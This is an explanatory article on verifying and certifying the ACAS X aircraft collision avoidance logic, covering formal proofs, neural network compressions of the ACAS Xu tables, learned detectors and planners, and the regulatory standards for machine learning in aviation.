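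*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) relaxes the most restrictive assumption, that the intruder flies straight. It treats the encounter as a game in which the intruder can change its vertical rate or, in some models, its direction, within limits. It proves that a pilot who starts in a safe region always has a manoeuvre that avoids an NMAC. The limits are necessary because nothing can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft that keeps turning the wrong way. The theorem does not establish that ACAS X will choose a safe manoeuvre, and Cleaveland and colleagues consider direct verification of the table infeasible. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) transfers the original theorem to a form of the safe region that is easier to compute, without repeating the whole proof.

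### A discount for starting over

Probabilistic model checking includes the probabilities that these proofs leave out. It calculates how likely an event is from every state of a model, so it can't miss a rare case in the model, as a simulation can. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (von Essen and Giannakopoulou, 2014) rebuilt the 2011 logic from its published description and checked it this way.

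From the worst starting state, the probability of a near mid-air collision was about 7 in 10,000. If the pilot always responded at once, that probability fell to about 2 in 100 million, so nearly all the risk in the model came from slow responses. In the remaining cases, the intruder had to change its vertical rate twice, at the wrong moments.

They also found encounters in which the system told the pilot to climb, ended the advisory and then told the pilot to descend. They suspected that the penalties encouraged this, and the 2011 values support that. A direct reversal carries a penalty of 0.01. Ending the advisory and issuing a new one a second later carries the same penalty, minus a credit of 0.0001 for the second without an advisory. The indirect reversal therefore had a slightly lower total penalty, although it is probably more confusing for the pilot. The online costs in the 2013 version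 remove this advantage by penalising both ending an advisory early and issuing a new one soon afterwards.

Surprisingly, a finer grid with the same penalties gave fewer alerts but more NMACs. The finer table achieved a lower expected penalty by trading some safety for fewer alerts. Penalties tuned for one grid can therefore produce a different balance between safety and alerts on another. When von Essen and Giannakopoulou searched for new penalties, a finer altitude grid reduced the NMAC probability by about 15% without making the other measures worse.

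### Forty-five small networks

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns. Its tables for turns take up more than 2 GB, too much for many aircraft computers, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). Kyle Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate an early version of the tables, reducing the storage to about 3 MB. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) reports that this caused no loss of performance in simulation. The networks have since become a standard test for verification software, but they are research approximations of a prototype, whereas the standardised ACAS Xu logic uses tables.

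There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Each takes the intruder's distance, two angles and two speeds, and estimates the penalty for each of five options: no alert, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

A network gives an answer for every possible input, so there is no finite list of entries to check. Each of its 300 hidden units outputs the larger of zero and its input, so each unit is either off or on. For any fixed pattern of off and on units, the network is a linear formula, but 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ patterns. Reluplex, a verification tool published in 2017, extends a standard algorithm for linear constraints to handle these on/off units. It searches a range of inputs for one that violates a stated property. If none exists, the property holds for every input in that range.

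ReluVal, another tool, calculates bounds on the output instead. Suppose a tiny network computes max(0, 2x − 1) − max(0, x) for x between 0 and 1, and its output must never exceed 0.6. The first term is at most 1 and the second is at least 0, so the output is at most 1, which is too loose a bound to prove the property. ReluVal can prove it by splitting the range in half. If x is between 0 and 0.5, the first term is 0, so the output can't exceed 0. If x is between 0.5 and 1, the second term is at least 0.5, so the output can't exceed 0.5. ReluVal also tracks how the terms depend on each other, which makes its bounds tighter.

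A typical property is that the network orders a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Some properties fail, including one about a distant and much slower intruder that fails on 34 of the 45 networks, according to *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023). Ordinary tools stop at the first counterexample, so they can't distinguish one bad input from a large bad region. The method in that paper counted at least 23,547 violations in one network, with inputs rounded to three decimal places. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) describes 125 regions in which Reluplex proved that the network always gives the same advisory.

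### A sensible turn can still end in a collision

Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties sanity checks. A right turn may be a sensible response to an intruder on the left, but if the network's output two seconds later is a left turn, the aircraft may end up where it started. Safety depends on the closed loop, in which each advisory affects the aircraft's position and that position determines the next advisory.

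To check the loop, Julian and Kochenderfer divided all possible situations into small cells. For each cell, they used ReluVal to find every advisory the network might give, then calculated every cell the aircraft could reach one second later. They repeated this until the set of reachable cells either included an NMAC or stopped changing. If the set stopped changing without including one, the system was safe under the assumed motion.

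They applied the method to two simplified systems of their own, modelled on early versions of ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu. The vertical system was provably safe against a level intruder if the pilot responded at once, even if the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 ft/s². With a three-second delay, the proof failed because the network kept reversing its advisory before the pilot had acted on the last one. Forbidding a second reversal, as ACAS X already did, restored the proof.

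The proof for the horizontal system was more fragile. It failed if turn rates varied slightly, if the intruder was as fast as the aircraft itself, or if position errors reached 5% of the range. A failed proof doesn't show that a collision can happen, because the method overestimates what the aircraft can reach. Julian and Kochenderfer gained some margin by lowering the alert penalty and retraining the networks, which then alerted more often. Guaranteeing safety in the worst case can therefore bring back unnecessary alerts, because the guarantee must hold however unlikely that case is.

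Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested the 45 networks directly. They assumed perfect sensors, instant responses and an intruder that flies straight. Starting from every possible near mid-air collision (NMAC), they worked backwards to see whether the networks' advisories could have led there. They rounded the inputs to a grid to keep the number of cases finite, then replayed any failure without rounding.

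They usually found a real failure within a minute. In one, the drone was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the network turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory flipped from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near mid-air collision (NMAC). At that moment the intruder passed directly behind the drone, where the measured angle jumps from −180° to 180°, and this jump probably caused the flip.

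Safety could be proved only for the version with rounded inputs. The proof worked with the drone fixed at 200 ft/s and the intruder at 185 ft/s. But for intruders at any speed up to 1,200 ft/s, it worked only if the drone flew at 1,000 ft/s or more, which is about 590 knots and faster than airliners cruise. With the original networks, an NMAC was found at 964 ft/s. Random simulation would probably have made the system look safer. In 150 million simulated encounters at the same altitude, no drone faster than 452 ft/s had an NMAC, whereas the backward search found one at 882 ft/s.

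Bak and Tran showed that a system can perform well on average and still cause collisions. They didn't run the original tables through the same encounters, so their results don't show whether compression caused the failures.

### Compressing the table without changing it

If storage is the only reason to use a network, an exact compression of the table would be better. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes one. A binary decision diagram is a sequence of yes-or-no questions in which branches that lead to the same answers are merged.

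The five-level example shows why this saves space. Its table has ten entries, one for each combination of five levels and two time steps. At most three questions give the same decisions: Is the aircraft at level 2 or −2 (no alert)? If not, is it at level 1 or −1 (alert)? If it is at level 0, is one step left (alert) or two (no alert)?

Each of the five ACAS Xu tables for turns covers about 90 million states, but neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so most branches merge. Boniol and colleagues confirmed that their diagrams match the tables in every state. They also compared one network for each table with the table's advice:

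| Representation of one table | Size | Agreement with the table |
|---|---|---|
| Original table | 944 MB | |
| Neural networks | 0.5 MB | 57–70% of states that need a turn, 92–99% of the rest |
| Networks plus parts of the table where they are unreliable | at least 65 MB | |
| Binary decision diagram | 1.8–2.8 MB | 100% |

The agreement figures may understate how well the networks imitate the tables they were trained on, which were an early version. If Boniol and colleagues used later tables, some of the disagreement comes from changes to the logic. A network can also disagree with its table and still be safe. Julian and Kochenderfer's vertical networks differed from their table about 5% of the time and were still provably safe under the stated assumptions. But the networks match the tables least often where a turn is needed, and a high overall accuracy would hide this because most states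 need no alert.

An exact diagram also makes verification simpler, because a computer can combine it with a diagram of the forbidden behaviour and check whether any state satisfies both. When Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties from the Reluplex study, four failed on at least one of the tables. At least one of those four originally concerned costs, which the diagrams don't store, so the two studies' tests can't have been identical. Still, a network that violates such a property may be copying its table correctly. Somebody then has to decide whether the table is wrong or there is a good reason for the optimised logic to violate the property.

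Part of the saving in space comes from dropping the costs, which ACAS X needs to choose between advisories when there are several intruders, to average over uncertain positions and to add penalties in flight. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that their version handles only one intruder, and estimate that storing the costs would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger. The diagrams make a neural network unnecessary for saving space when there is a single intruder at a known position, but nobody has yet shown that an exact diagram would be small enough for the full decision.

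## How could the same method turn a learned model's output into an alert?

The ACAS Xu networks approximate a finished table. A learned model could instead replace the tracking program and estimate the current situation, for example from camera images. The rest of the ACAS X method could stay much the same.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes an alert that could work this way. It warns pilots who are taxiing toward a restricted part of an airport. A camera films the view ahead, and a neural network checks each image for "No Entry" signs. Pilots should notice the signs themselves, so the alert is a backup, like TCAS.

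| Part of ACAS X | Counterpart in the runway alert |
|---|---|
| Belief state from the tracking program | Probability that a sign is ahead, and its distance |
| Penalties for an NMAC and an alert | Penalties for entering a restricted area and for alerting the crew |
| Table of expected costs | Expected costs of alerting now and of waiting for another image |
| Replay of recorded encounters | Replay of video from ordinary taxiing, to count needless alerts |

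Pai's own, simpler rule is to alert when the network has found a sign in enough of 12 successive images. The required number follows from a safety target that the alert fail no more than once in 1,000 flight hours, which leaves the detector a failure probability of 0.0002 per flight. A separate limit, also one in 1,000 flight hours, applies to malfunctions of the alert. Unlike the penalties in ACAS X, neither limit determines how many needless alerts are worth accepting to prevent one missed sign.

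The ACAS X method would also consider waiting. By Pai's figures, an aircraft taxiing at 30 knots travels 46 m while the pilot reacts and another 20 m while it brakes. The network has to detect the sign from 85 m away, which leaves about 1.2 seconds for collecting images. Suppose that entering the restricted area carries a penalty of 1, an alert carries a penalty of 0.01, and an alert always prevents the entry. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, the system should alert if the probability of a sign is above 1%. Before then, it should wait if the next image is likely to show whether there is a sign, because waiting avoids the 0.01 penalty if there is none.

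This planner would need only a few variables, such as distance, speed and whether the alert has already sounded. Other alerts would be harder to plan. ACAS X can reduce all horizontal movement to the time left because climbing hardly affects that movement, but a driver who brakes after a warning changes what the cars behind will do, and every pedestrian or cyclist nearby adds more variables.

### Confident and wrong

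The method is most vulnerable to errors in the belief. In the five-level example with two steps left, suppose a detector gives level 1 a probability of 95% and level 0 a probability of 5%. The expected cost is then 0.12875 for waiting and 0.126 for climbing, so the system advises a climb. If the two levels are in fact equally likely, waiting costs 0.1625 and climbing costs 0.18, so the system should have waited. The pilot gets an unnecessary alert even though the table, the penalties and the averaging are all correct.

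A detector can still cause the mistake after passing a calibration check, which tests whether the aircraft is at level 1 in 95% of the cases where the detector reports 95%. Suppose that 90% of these reports come from clear air, where the aircraft is always at level 1, and 10% from haze, where it is equally likely to be at either level. The reports are then right 95% of the time overall. Climbing saves 0.005 in clear air and loses 0.0175 in haze, so it is the better response on average, and engineers would see no fault in the average results. If the same system moved to a region where haze accounted for more than 22% of the reports, climbing would become the worse response. Engineers could check calibration separately in haze, but they would first have to identify haze as a condition to test.

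Other errors raise the expected cost much more. With one step left at level 0, missing the intruder raises it from 0.30 to 0.50, an increase more than ten times the loss from climbing in haze.

### Twelve images, one mistake

An error does less harm if the next measurement is likely to correct it. But as Pai notes, a fixed network always gives the same answer to the same image, and 12 images taken within 1.2 seconds look very similar.

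Suppose the runway alert requires three detections in 12 images, and the network misses the sign in 30% of images. If the misses are independent, the alert fails for about 2 signs in 10,000. If the network instead finds 70% of signs in every image and the other 30% in none, perhaps because they are dirty or badly lit, the miss rate per image is still 30%, but the alert fails for 3,000 signs in 10,000.

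*The missing link* (2021) draws the same distinction for automated driving. Danger comes from sequences of errors, but a detector works on single images, so a safety argument has to connect the two. In one case in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses and five more lead to a crash, though scattered misses would do no harm. In driving simulations reported in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), detecting the vehicle ahead more often reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%, and the length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect.

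Persistent errors can also make a tracker overconfident. Suppose levels 0 and 1 start out equally likely, and each of four images looks twice as likely to come from level 1 as from level 0. A tracker that treats the images as independent calculates odds of 16 to 1 for level 1, a probability of 94%, which is enough to trigger a climb. If the same haze distorted all four images, they provide only as much evidence as one image, and the probability is 67%.

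The value of waiting changes too. At an even split, waiting is better only if the next second is likely to reveal the level. If the haze persists, climbing at once is better, as in the earlier case of a failed sensor. The planner therefore needs estimates of how reliable the present image is and whether the next one will add information.

ACAS X also has persistent errors. Katz and colleagues note that errors in the intruder's measured bearing are correlated over time. But engineers can describe these errors statistically by comparing measured bearings with true ones. A network's errors are much harder to describe this way because they may depend on lighting, background and other features that nobody has listed.

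### Training a detector on the cost of its mistakes

Some errors do much more harm than others, so a detector should learn to avoid the most harmful ones first. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) tried this with a network that looks for aircraft in simulated camera images. When the network detects an intruder, the aircraft obtains the intruder's position by other means, and a small controller modelled loosely on ACAS X decides whether to climb or descend.

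Corso and colleagues used dynamic programming a second time to calculate how much a missed detection adds to the expected cost in each situation. In the five-level example, a miss with one step left adds 0.20 at level 0 and 0.15 at level 1. With two steps left, it adds nothing at level 0, where the system would wait anyway, and 0.005 at level 1. They added this cost to the score that training minimises and generated more training images of the situations where a miss matters most.

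The test used 1,000 simulated encounters that would all have ended in an NMAC without action. Compared with ordinary training on the same number of images, the new images alone reduced NMACs by 33%, and both changes together reduced them by 37%. The network detected 39% of aircraft in a separate set of images, compared with 38% before, so it became safer mainly by detecting aircraft when detection mattered.

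Corso and colleagues left false detections out of the cost because these don't cause collisions. They checked that the safety gain hadn't come from the network reporting aircraft more freely, and the share of detections that were correct stayed at about 78 or 79%. But every image in that check contained an aircraft, so it didn't measure how often the network would report one in an empty sky. The encounters can't show needless alerts either, because an alert was justified in all of them. The same calculation could assign a cost to each false detection, based on the alerts it would cause.

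Their method also assumes that the chance of a miss depends only on the present situation. This assumption excludes trackers that combine several images, so the method leaves out much of the problem of persistent errors.

### Learning the planner itself

The planner can also be learned. ACAS Xu has separate tables for turns and for climbs, because a combined table would be too large. In *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System*, Cone, Owen and colleagues (2022) instead used a neural network that chooses turns and climbs together. The network learned by trial and error in simulated encounters, with penalties for NMACs, alerts, reversals and ending an alert.

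An earlier version had performed worse than ACAS Xu, partly because nobody had tuned its penalties. Cone and colleagues tuned them with a surrogate model, as engineers had done for ACAS X, and used ACAS Xu's results as targets. They tried 147 combinations and tested each on 50,000 encounters, half of which would have ended in an NMAC without action.

| Logic | NMACs | Alerts | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
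| ACAS Xu | 0.10% | 19.5% | 0.29% |
| Network with original penalties | 0.62% | 16.0% | 1.87% |
| Network with tuned penalties | 0.24% | 21.6% | 0.47% |

Tuning reduced NMACs by 61% and reversals by 75%, but the network still allowed more than twice as many NMACs as ACAS Xu and alerted 11% more often. Some of the safety gain came from alerting more, since the tuned network gave about 15 extra alerts for each NMAC it prevented. The final comparison used the same encounters as the tuning, so it doesn't show how well the network would do on new ones.

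More fundamentally, the penalties didn't reliably determine the behaviour. Dynamic programming produces the same table every time from the same model and penalties. A network starts from random values and learns from random samples, so Cone and colleagues trained three networks for each combination of penalties. With one combination, the three alerted in 19%, 32% and 92% of encounters. The search kept returning to such unstable combinations because their varied results made them look worth exploring, and the researchers had to choose some combinations by hand. The combination they finally selected gave alert rates from 19% to 27%. Such instability undermines one of the main attractions of the ACAS X method, that people can set the trade-off between alerts and collisions by choosing a penalty.

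Many of the networks alerted almost all the time. Cone and colleagues suspect the training data, in which about 40% of encounters would have led to an NMAC without action. In a sample of 50,000 encounters from the encounter model, 544 (1.1%) would have. A pattern of movement that is ten times as common before an NMAC as otherwise would therefore indicate an 87% chance of an NMAC in the training data, but a 10% chance in the encounter model. Training on too many dangerous encounters has much the same effect as lowering the alert penalty without anyone choosing the new value.

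Katz and colleagues, several of whom worked on ACAS X, say such learned planners are often brittle. This suggests it is safer to learn the belief and calculate the plan, if the planner needs few enough variables to make the calculation feasible.

### Adjusting one number in a trusted rule

If the planner needs too many variables for a table, people could still write the rule and let an optimiser adjust part of it. *Optimized and Trusted Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Sunberg, Kochenderfer and Pavone, 2016) starts with a simple rule for a drone. The rule assumes that the intruder will fly straight, and picks the heading closest to the drone's destination that keeps the two aircraft a set distance apart. A large distance is safe but causes many needless turns, so Sunberg and colleagues used dynamic programming to choose the distance at each step from five values between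 500 and 2,000 ft.

The researchers counted departures from the planned path in 10,000 simulated encounters, about 1,000 of which would have ended in an NMAC without a turn. They calculated the risk ratio from a separate set of 10,000 encounters, all of which would have ended in an NMAC without a turn. At a risk ratio of 5%, adjusting the distance led to about 10% fewer departures than keeping it fixed. Compared with a policy free to choose any turn, the adjusted rule caused 18% more departures and the fixed rule 31% more. These differences give a rough estimate of how many extra departures result from keeping a rule that people can understand.

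A learned model could adjust the distance in the same way. Even if the model chose badly, the drone would still follow the rule, so reviewers would need to check that the rule is acceptable at every permitted distance. But the simulations assumed a perfect sensor and an intruder that moved as the optimiser expected. If a learned detector misses the intruder, the rule can't keep the drone away from it at any distance setting.

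### Limiting missed warnings first

All of these methods need a model of what happens next, and most need penalties. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) starts instead with the share of dangerous situations that are allowed to pass without a warning.

Suppose a model predicts how close another car will come, and engineers have collected 39 situations that became dangerous. They rank these by predicted distance. If the next dangerous situation is drawn in the same way, it is equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the ranking. The system alerts unless the new situation has one of the two largest predicted distances, so it misses 2 out of 40 dangerous situations on average, or 5%. This rate holds even if the predictions are poor. It also holds if danger becomes more or less common, because the ranking uses only dangerous examples.

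Poor predictions lead to more needless alerts, rather than more missed failures than the limit allows. Luo and colleagues tested the method on recorded driving, with about 50 to 70 dangerous examples in one set of data, and needless alerts stayed well below 1% of safe situations. For a robot that picks up objects, a 5% limit on missed failures led to alerts before 11% of successful grasps. When they replaced the robot's predictions with random numbers, the limit still held, but the system alerted before 90 to 95% of successful grasps.

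The limit also leaves implicit how many needless alerts engineers accept to avoid one miss. Allowing the robot system to miss 10% of failures instead of 5% reduced needless alerts from 11% to 4%. If half of all grasps fail, each additional miss avoids 1.4 needless alerts. If one grasp in 100 fails, it avoids about 140. The same 5% limit can therefore be far too strict at one failure rate and too lax at another. Engineers should convert the limit into needless alerts per miss for the conditions they expect, as they should with the weights in an automated search.

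The 5% limit is an average over all dangerous situations, so if 5% of them occur in fog, the system could miss every one of those and still meet the limit. A stricter limit also requires more examples. To allow only one miss in 1,000, engineers need at least 999 dangerous situations. With fewer, the method would have to alert every time to meet the limit. Simulation could supply the examples, but the guarantee would then apply to simulated situations. A later study, *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), fitted a warning system for a small drone to 25 unsafe flights, which is enough for a limit of about 4% but not for one in 1,000.

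### A camera that works against the sky

*Demonstrating ViSafe* (Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone fitted with cameras and a neural network that finds other aircraft and estimates their distance. The drone steers itself away from them instead of alerting a pilot, but it still has to decide when to act.

The controller uses a condition on distance and closing speed that makes the drone turn earlier when the gap is closing faster. The researchers tuned its constants by hand. The controller changes the planned flight as little as it can while meeting the condition, but it doesn't weigh the risk of a collision against the drawbacks of a needless turn. A false detection therefore has the same effect as a real aircraft. Kapoor and colleagues report that false detections often disturbed the controller, so they added filters to remove most of them.

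In 12,000 simulated encounters across ten kinds of weather and light, the risk ratio was 0.10 when the intruder was above the horizon and 0.91 when it was below, where a camera has to pick it out against the ground. The average of 0.51 describes neither case. In 12 flight tests of the same three kinds of encounter, the drone kept its distance in all six with the intruder above the horizon and in two of the six with it below. An intruder below the horizon may stay there for the whole encounter, so waiting for more images wouldn't necessarily help. An ACAS X-style planner could allow for this by including the background in its belief, but it couldn't compensate if the detector never found the intruder.

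In every simulated encounter, the aircraft would have come too close without action, and none of the measures counts needless turns. The results therefore don't show how often the drone would leave its course in ordinary traffic.

### No old alert to compare with

Ordinary traffic is the easier part of the test to record. Engineers could run a new alert silently during normal operations and count how often it would have sounded, without needing recordings of a predecessor's alerts.

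Demonstrating a low rate of needless alerts takes a lot of operating time. If a system runs for N hours without a needless alert, the true rate could still be as high as about three per N hours, at 95% confidence. The ViSafe team flew for about 80 hours, which would rule out only rates above roughly one in 27 hours, even if there had been no needless turns. Demonstrating a rate as low as that of all ACAS Xa RAs in Europe, one in 18,800 flight hours, would take more than 56,000 hours without a needless alert.

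A silent test also doesn't show how people respond to alerts. ACAS X engineers could study recordings of pilots who obeyed, ignored or contradicted TCAS II. The designers of a new alert have to guess this behaviour or measure it in a simulator, and a wrong guess affects both the expected benefit of an alert and the best time to give it.

ACAS X engineers could largely avoid choosing an exchange rate between safety and needless alerts because they could aim to outperform TCAS II. Cone and colleagues similarly took their targets from ACAS Xu. The first alert for a danger can't meet such a standard, because even one needless alert is more than there were before. Its designers have to choose the exchange rate themselves and defend it.

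## Would regulators accept a learned alert as they accepted this table?

Regulators would not yet accept a learned alert if a missing or wrong alert could lead to a mid-air collision. As of December 2026, the draft standard for machine learning in aircraft stops one level below the rigour that the FAA requires of ACAS X. Regulators are more open to learned models that give less critical advice, and the FAA has agreed with one manufacturer on how to certify a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes. Even for such uses, regulators want evidence that nobody had to produce for ACAS X, mainly about the data behind the model.

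### One logic for every manufacturer

The FAA planned the route to approval in 2012, while engineers were still tuning the logic. Prototypes would come first, and then RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe would write a joint performance standard. According to Katz and colleagues, regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators, and pilot and controller unions take part in such work. The designers regularly report safety and alert figures to the committees, outside groups often run their own evaluations, and the committees publish the standard once they agree. RTCA published the first edition, DO-385, in 2018. A later evaluation by EUROCONTROL influenced the current edition, DO-385A, which EUROCAE publishes as ED-256A.

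The standard contains the logic, written in the programming language Julia, and manufacturers use the table that comes with it. The TCAS II standard used pseudocode, which only "a small set of people really understand", Castle told a safety forum (Rosenkrans, 2014, *ACAS X*). Manufacturers may program ACAS X in other languages and for other hardware, according to EUROCAE. They may also depart from some requirements if they prove equivalent performance but, according to the catalogue entry in GlobalSpec, not from the rules that keep different aircraft's systems compatible. The standard also sets out tests for the equipment. A manufacturer therefore has to show that its unit behaves as the standard prescribes, but not that the advisories are good, because the committees have already judged that.

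The FAA's order for the equipment, TSO-C219, took effect in February 2020. Maggard explains that it classes a missing or incorrect RA as a hazardous failure, so manufacturers must develop the software to Level B, the second strictest of five levels. Pilots also look out for traffic and controllers keep aircraft apart, so the FAA tolerates a higher probability of failure than usual at this level. But manufacturers can't use those safeguards to argue that a missing RA is a minor failure.

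ICAO consulted its member states in 2020, received replies from 51 of them and from six international organisations, and adopted its amendment in March 2022. It based its case on simulations in which near mid-air collisions were about 20% less likely with ACAS Xa than with TCAS II, and there were fewer unnecessary alerts and reversals.

### A correction that had to wait

Engineers can compute a new table in minutes, but changing the approved logic takes much longer. EUROCONTROL found that some of ACAS Xa's level-off advisories made aircraft cross altitudes. A proposed correction, Change Proposal 2, removed about half of these cases, according to the minutes in RTCA's *Special Committee 147* (2022). But in EUROCONTROL's simulations it also seemed to cause more NMACs in encounters like the one at Überlingen, especially when one pilot ignored the RA. MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran its own comparison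 and found this loss small compared with the gain.

EUROCONTROL's model of those encounters was new, and collecting the radar data to check it would take at least a year. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) needed the finished standard by July 2023 for its new rule. In November 2022, with the FAA abstaining, the committees left the correction out of DO-385A but kept the option of adopting it later.

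That was a sensible decision, since ACAS Xa was safer overall than TCAS II even without the correction. A learned alert would probably face the same delay after every retraining. Retraining a network to fix one fault can change its advice anywhere, so the committees would have to repeat the whole evaluation. Chance differences between training runs, like those Cone and colleagues found, could add unintended changes.

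### What a network shares with the table

Every aircraft with ACAS Xa carries the same table, which doesn't change in flight. Engineers can freeze a trained network in the same way and publish its weights in a standard. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, the FAA distinguishes such "learned" systems from "learning" ones, which keep adapting in service, and will approve only learned ones at first. The program that runs a network is short, like the algorithm that reads the table, and mostly multiplies and adds.

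Software testers normally confirm that their tests have run every part of a program, but this check is nearly useless for short programs. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, point out that a single test can run every part of a neural network, because every input passes through all of its neurons. Similarly, a few lookups can run most of the lookup code in ACAS X while reading only a tiny part of the table. When regulators accepted ACAS X, they were already relying more on statistics from simulated encounters than on checks of individual lines of code.

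Engineers could gather the same kind of statistics for a learned planner. If it took the same inputs as the table, they could run it through the same encounters and compare its near mid-air collisions and alerts with those of ACAS Xa. A camera-based alert would also need realistic images of each encounter in all kinds of weather and light, and radar recordings can't supply those images.

### Is ACAS X itself machine learning?

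MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a description of the Lincoln Laboratory project, says the ACAS X family of systems "use machine learning to optimize traffic alerts". Katz and colleagues treat machine learning as a step beyond the ACAS X table. Their usage is more accurate, because dynamic programming computes the table from a motion model and penalties that people wrote, without training examples. Engineers did fit models to data elsewhere in the project, to generate test encounters and to search for good penalties.

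The machine-learning label matters because *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE International and EUROCAE's draft standard for machine learning in aviation, covers nothing above Level C in its first issue. The RA software in ACAS Xa has to meet the stricter Level B. If regulators had classed the table as machine learning and applied this limit, manufacturers couldn't have used the standard to get it approved.

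Yet a learning program could produce almost the same table. In the five-level example, it could simulate each option many times and average the penalties, which is a simple form of reinforcement learning. With enough trials, its table would give the same advisories as the calculated one. At level 1 with two steps left, the expected penalty is 0.125 for waiting and 0.12 for climbing. Even if the program were given the expected penalties one step later, it would need about 2,000 trials of each option to tell the two apart reliably. With fewer trials it might select waiting, which would add only 0.005 to the expected penalty.

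Regulators could reasonably ask for proof that the program had run enough trials, which they wouldn't need for a calculated table. But if a computer had confirmed that both tables gave the same advisory in every state, regulators would have little reason to approve one and refuse the other.

### What the rules ask for in late 2026

EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. It planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to the different areas of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). In June 2026 it released a draft third issue of its guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and operations with no human user present (EASA, 2026). Until the rules are final, EASA can set special conditions for individual applicants. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only supervised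 learning completed before deployment, and no learned components at Level A or B.

The central requirement is "learning assurance", meaning evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model works on new inputs. ACAS X has counterparts to some of this evidence, but they are often much simpler.

| Evidence for a learned model | Nearest counterpart in ACAS X |
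|---|---|
| The training data represent the conditions of use | None for the table, which has no training data; radar data for the test encounters |
| A numerical limit on errors with new inputs | A calculated cost at every grid point, with interpolation in between |
| A way to recognise inputs outside the design range | Limits on altitude, vertical rate and time |
| The installed model performs like the trained one | Standard tests of each manufacturer's equipment |
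| Explanations for engineers and pilots | Plots of the best advisory; the same advisories as TCAS II |
| Monitoring for changed conditions in service | Ground recordings of RAs |

If developers test a network on 10,000 independent images, a standard statistical bound guarantees with 95% confidence that its true error rate on new images is at most about 1.2 percentage points above the measured rate. The bound is hard to apply because it holds only if the test images are a fair sample of what the camera will capture in service, including fog and other rare conditions.

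Inputs outside the design range are a similar problem. With the 2011 table, a program only had to check that each variable was within the grid's range. An image taken in unfamiliar haze consists of ordinary pixel values, so a range check would not catch it. Developers have to define the range in terms of weather, light and location, and find a way to tell when the aircraft has left it. EASA (2026) also expects somebody to monitor the deployed system for data drift, a gradual change in the inputs that can make a model less accurate.

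According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA doesn't specify the tools or processes for meeting these objectives, so how to meet them remains an open question. The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard, ARP6983/ED-324, should fill part of the gap by adding a development process for the learned component. The process covers requirements, data, training and a check that the model still performs as well on the aircraft's computer.

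Work on the standard, ED-324, has been slow. The joint committee dates from 2019, but its first ballot on the draft ended only in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists the standard as under development, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives a target of 31 December 2026. The first issue will not cover reinforcement learning, which has to wait for a second.

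The first issue also leaves out human factors, which is a serious omission for an alert. A developer could follow the draft standard and still produce an alert that pilots don't trust, so regulators would have to examine pilot acceptance separately.

The FAA has no detailed rules of its own for learned models. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance recommends using existing certification methods wherever they work, starting with non-critical functions and settling new questions case by case. In meetings with industry, the FAA has listed properties that developers should measure in the finished model, including its expected error, how confident developers can be in its output, how much that output changes after a small change in input, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. The FAA worries that ARP6983 deals mainly with how developers build a model and too little with how the finished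 model behaves. The FAA's approach would make more sense for the two matching five-level tables, because they behave the same and differ only in how they were developed.

An early test case was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. It resembles the networks that imitate the ACAS Xu tables, since the algorithm it replaces can supply a reference answer for any input. Collins described the network's design, training data, intended conditions of use and test results, and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could satisfy its existing requirements. Cofer, one of the three people who reported this, works for Collins. The function is at Level D, two levels below RA software, and the pilot can safely ignore a poor recommendation.

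### How far the approval of ACAS X helps

Katz and colleagues see the move from the written rules of TCAS II to an optimised table as an important step toward accepting more complex decision systems. They hope this experience can inspire the new processes that machine learning will need. Bezzecchi and colleagues put more weight on how a learned network differs. Its behaviour comes from data, so engineers can't trace its weights back to written requirements as they can with ordinary code.

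Nobody can trace a single entry in the ACAS X table to a written requirement either. But anyone with the motion model and the penalties can recompute that entry, and critics can argue about whether the model is realistic. A detector has no such model, because nobody can write down what a "No Entry" sign looks like in every light. The approval of ACAS X is therefore a useful precedent for a planner that calculates when to alert, but much less useful for a learned detector.

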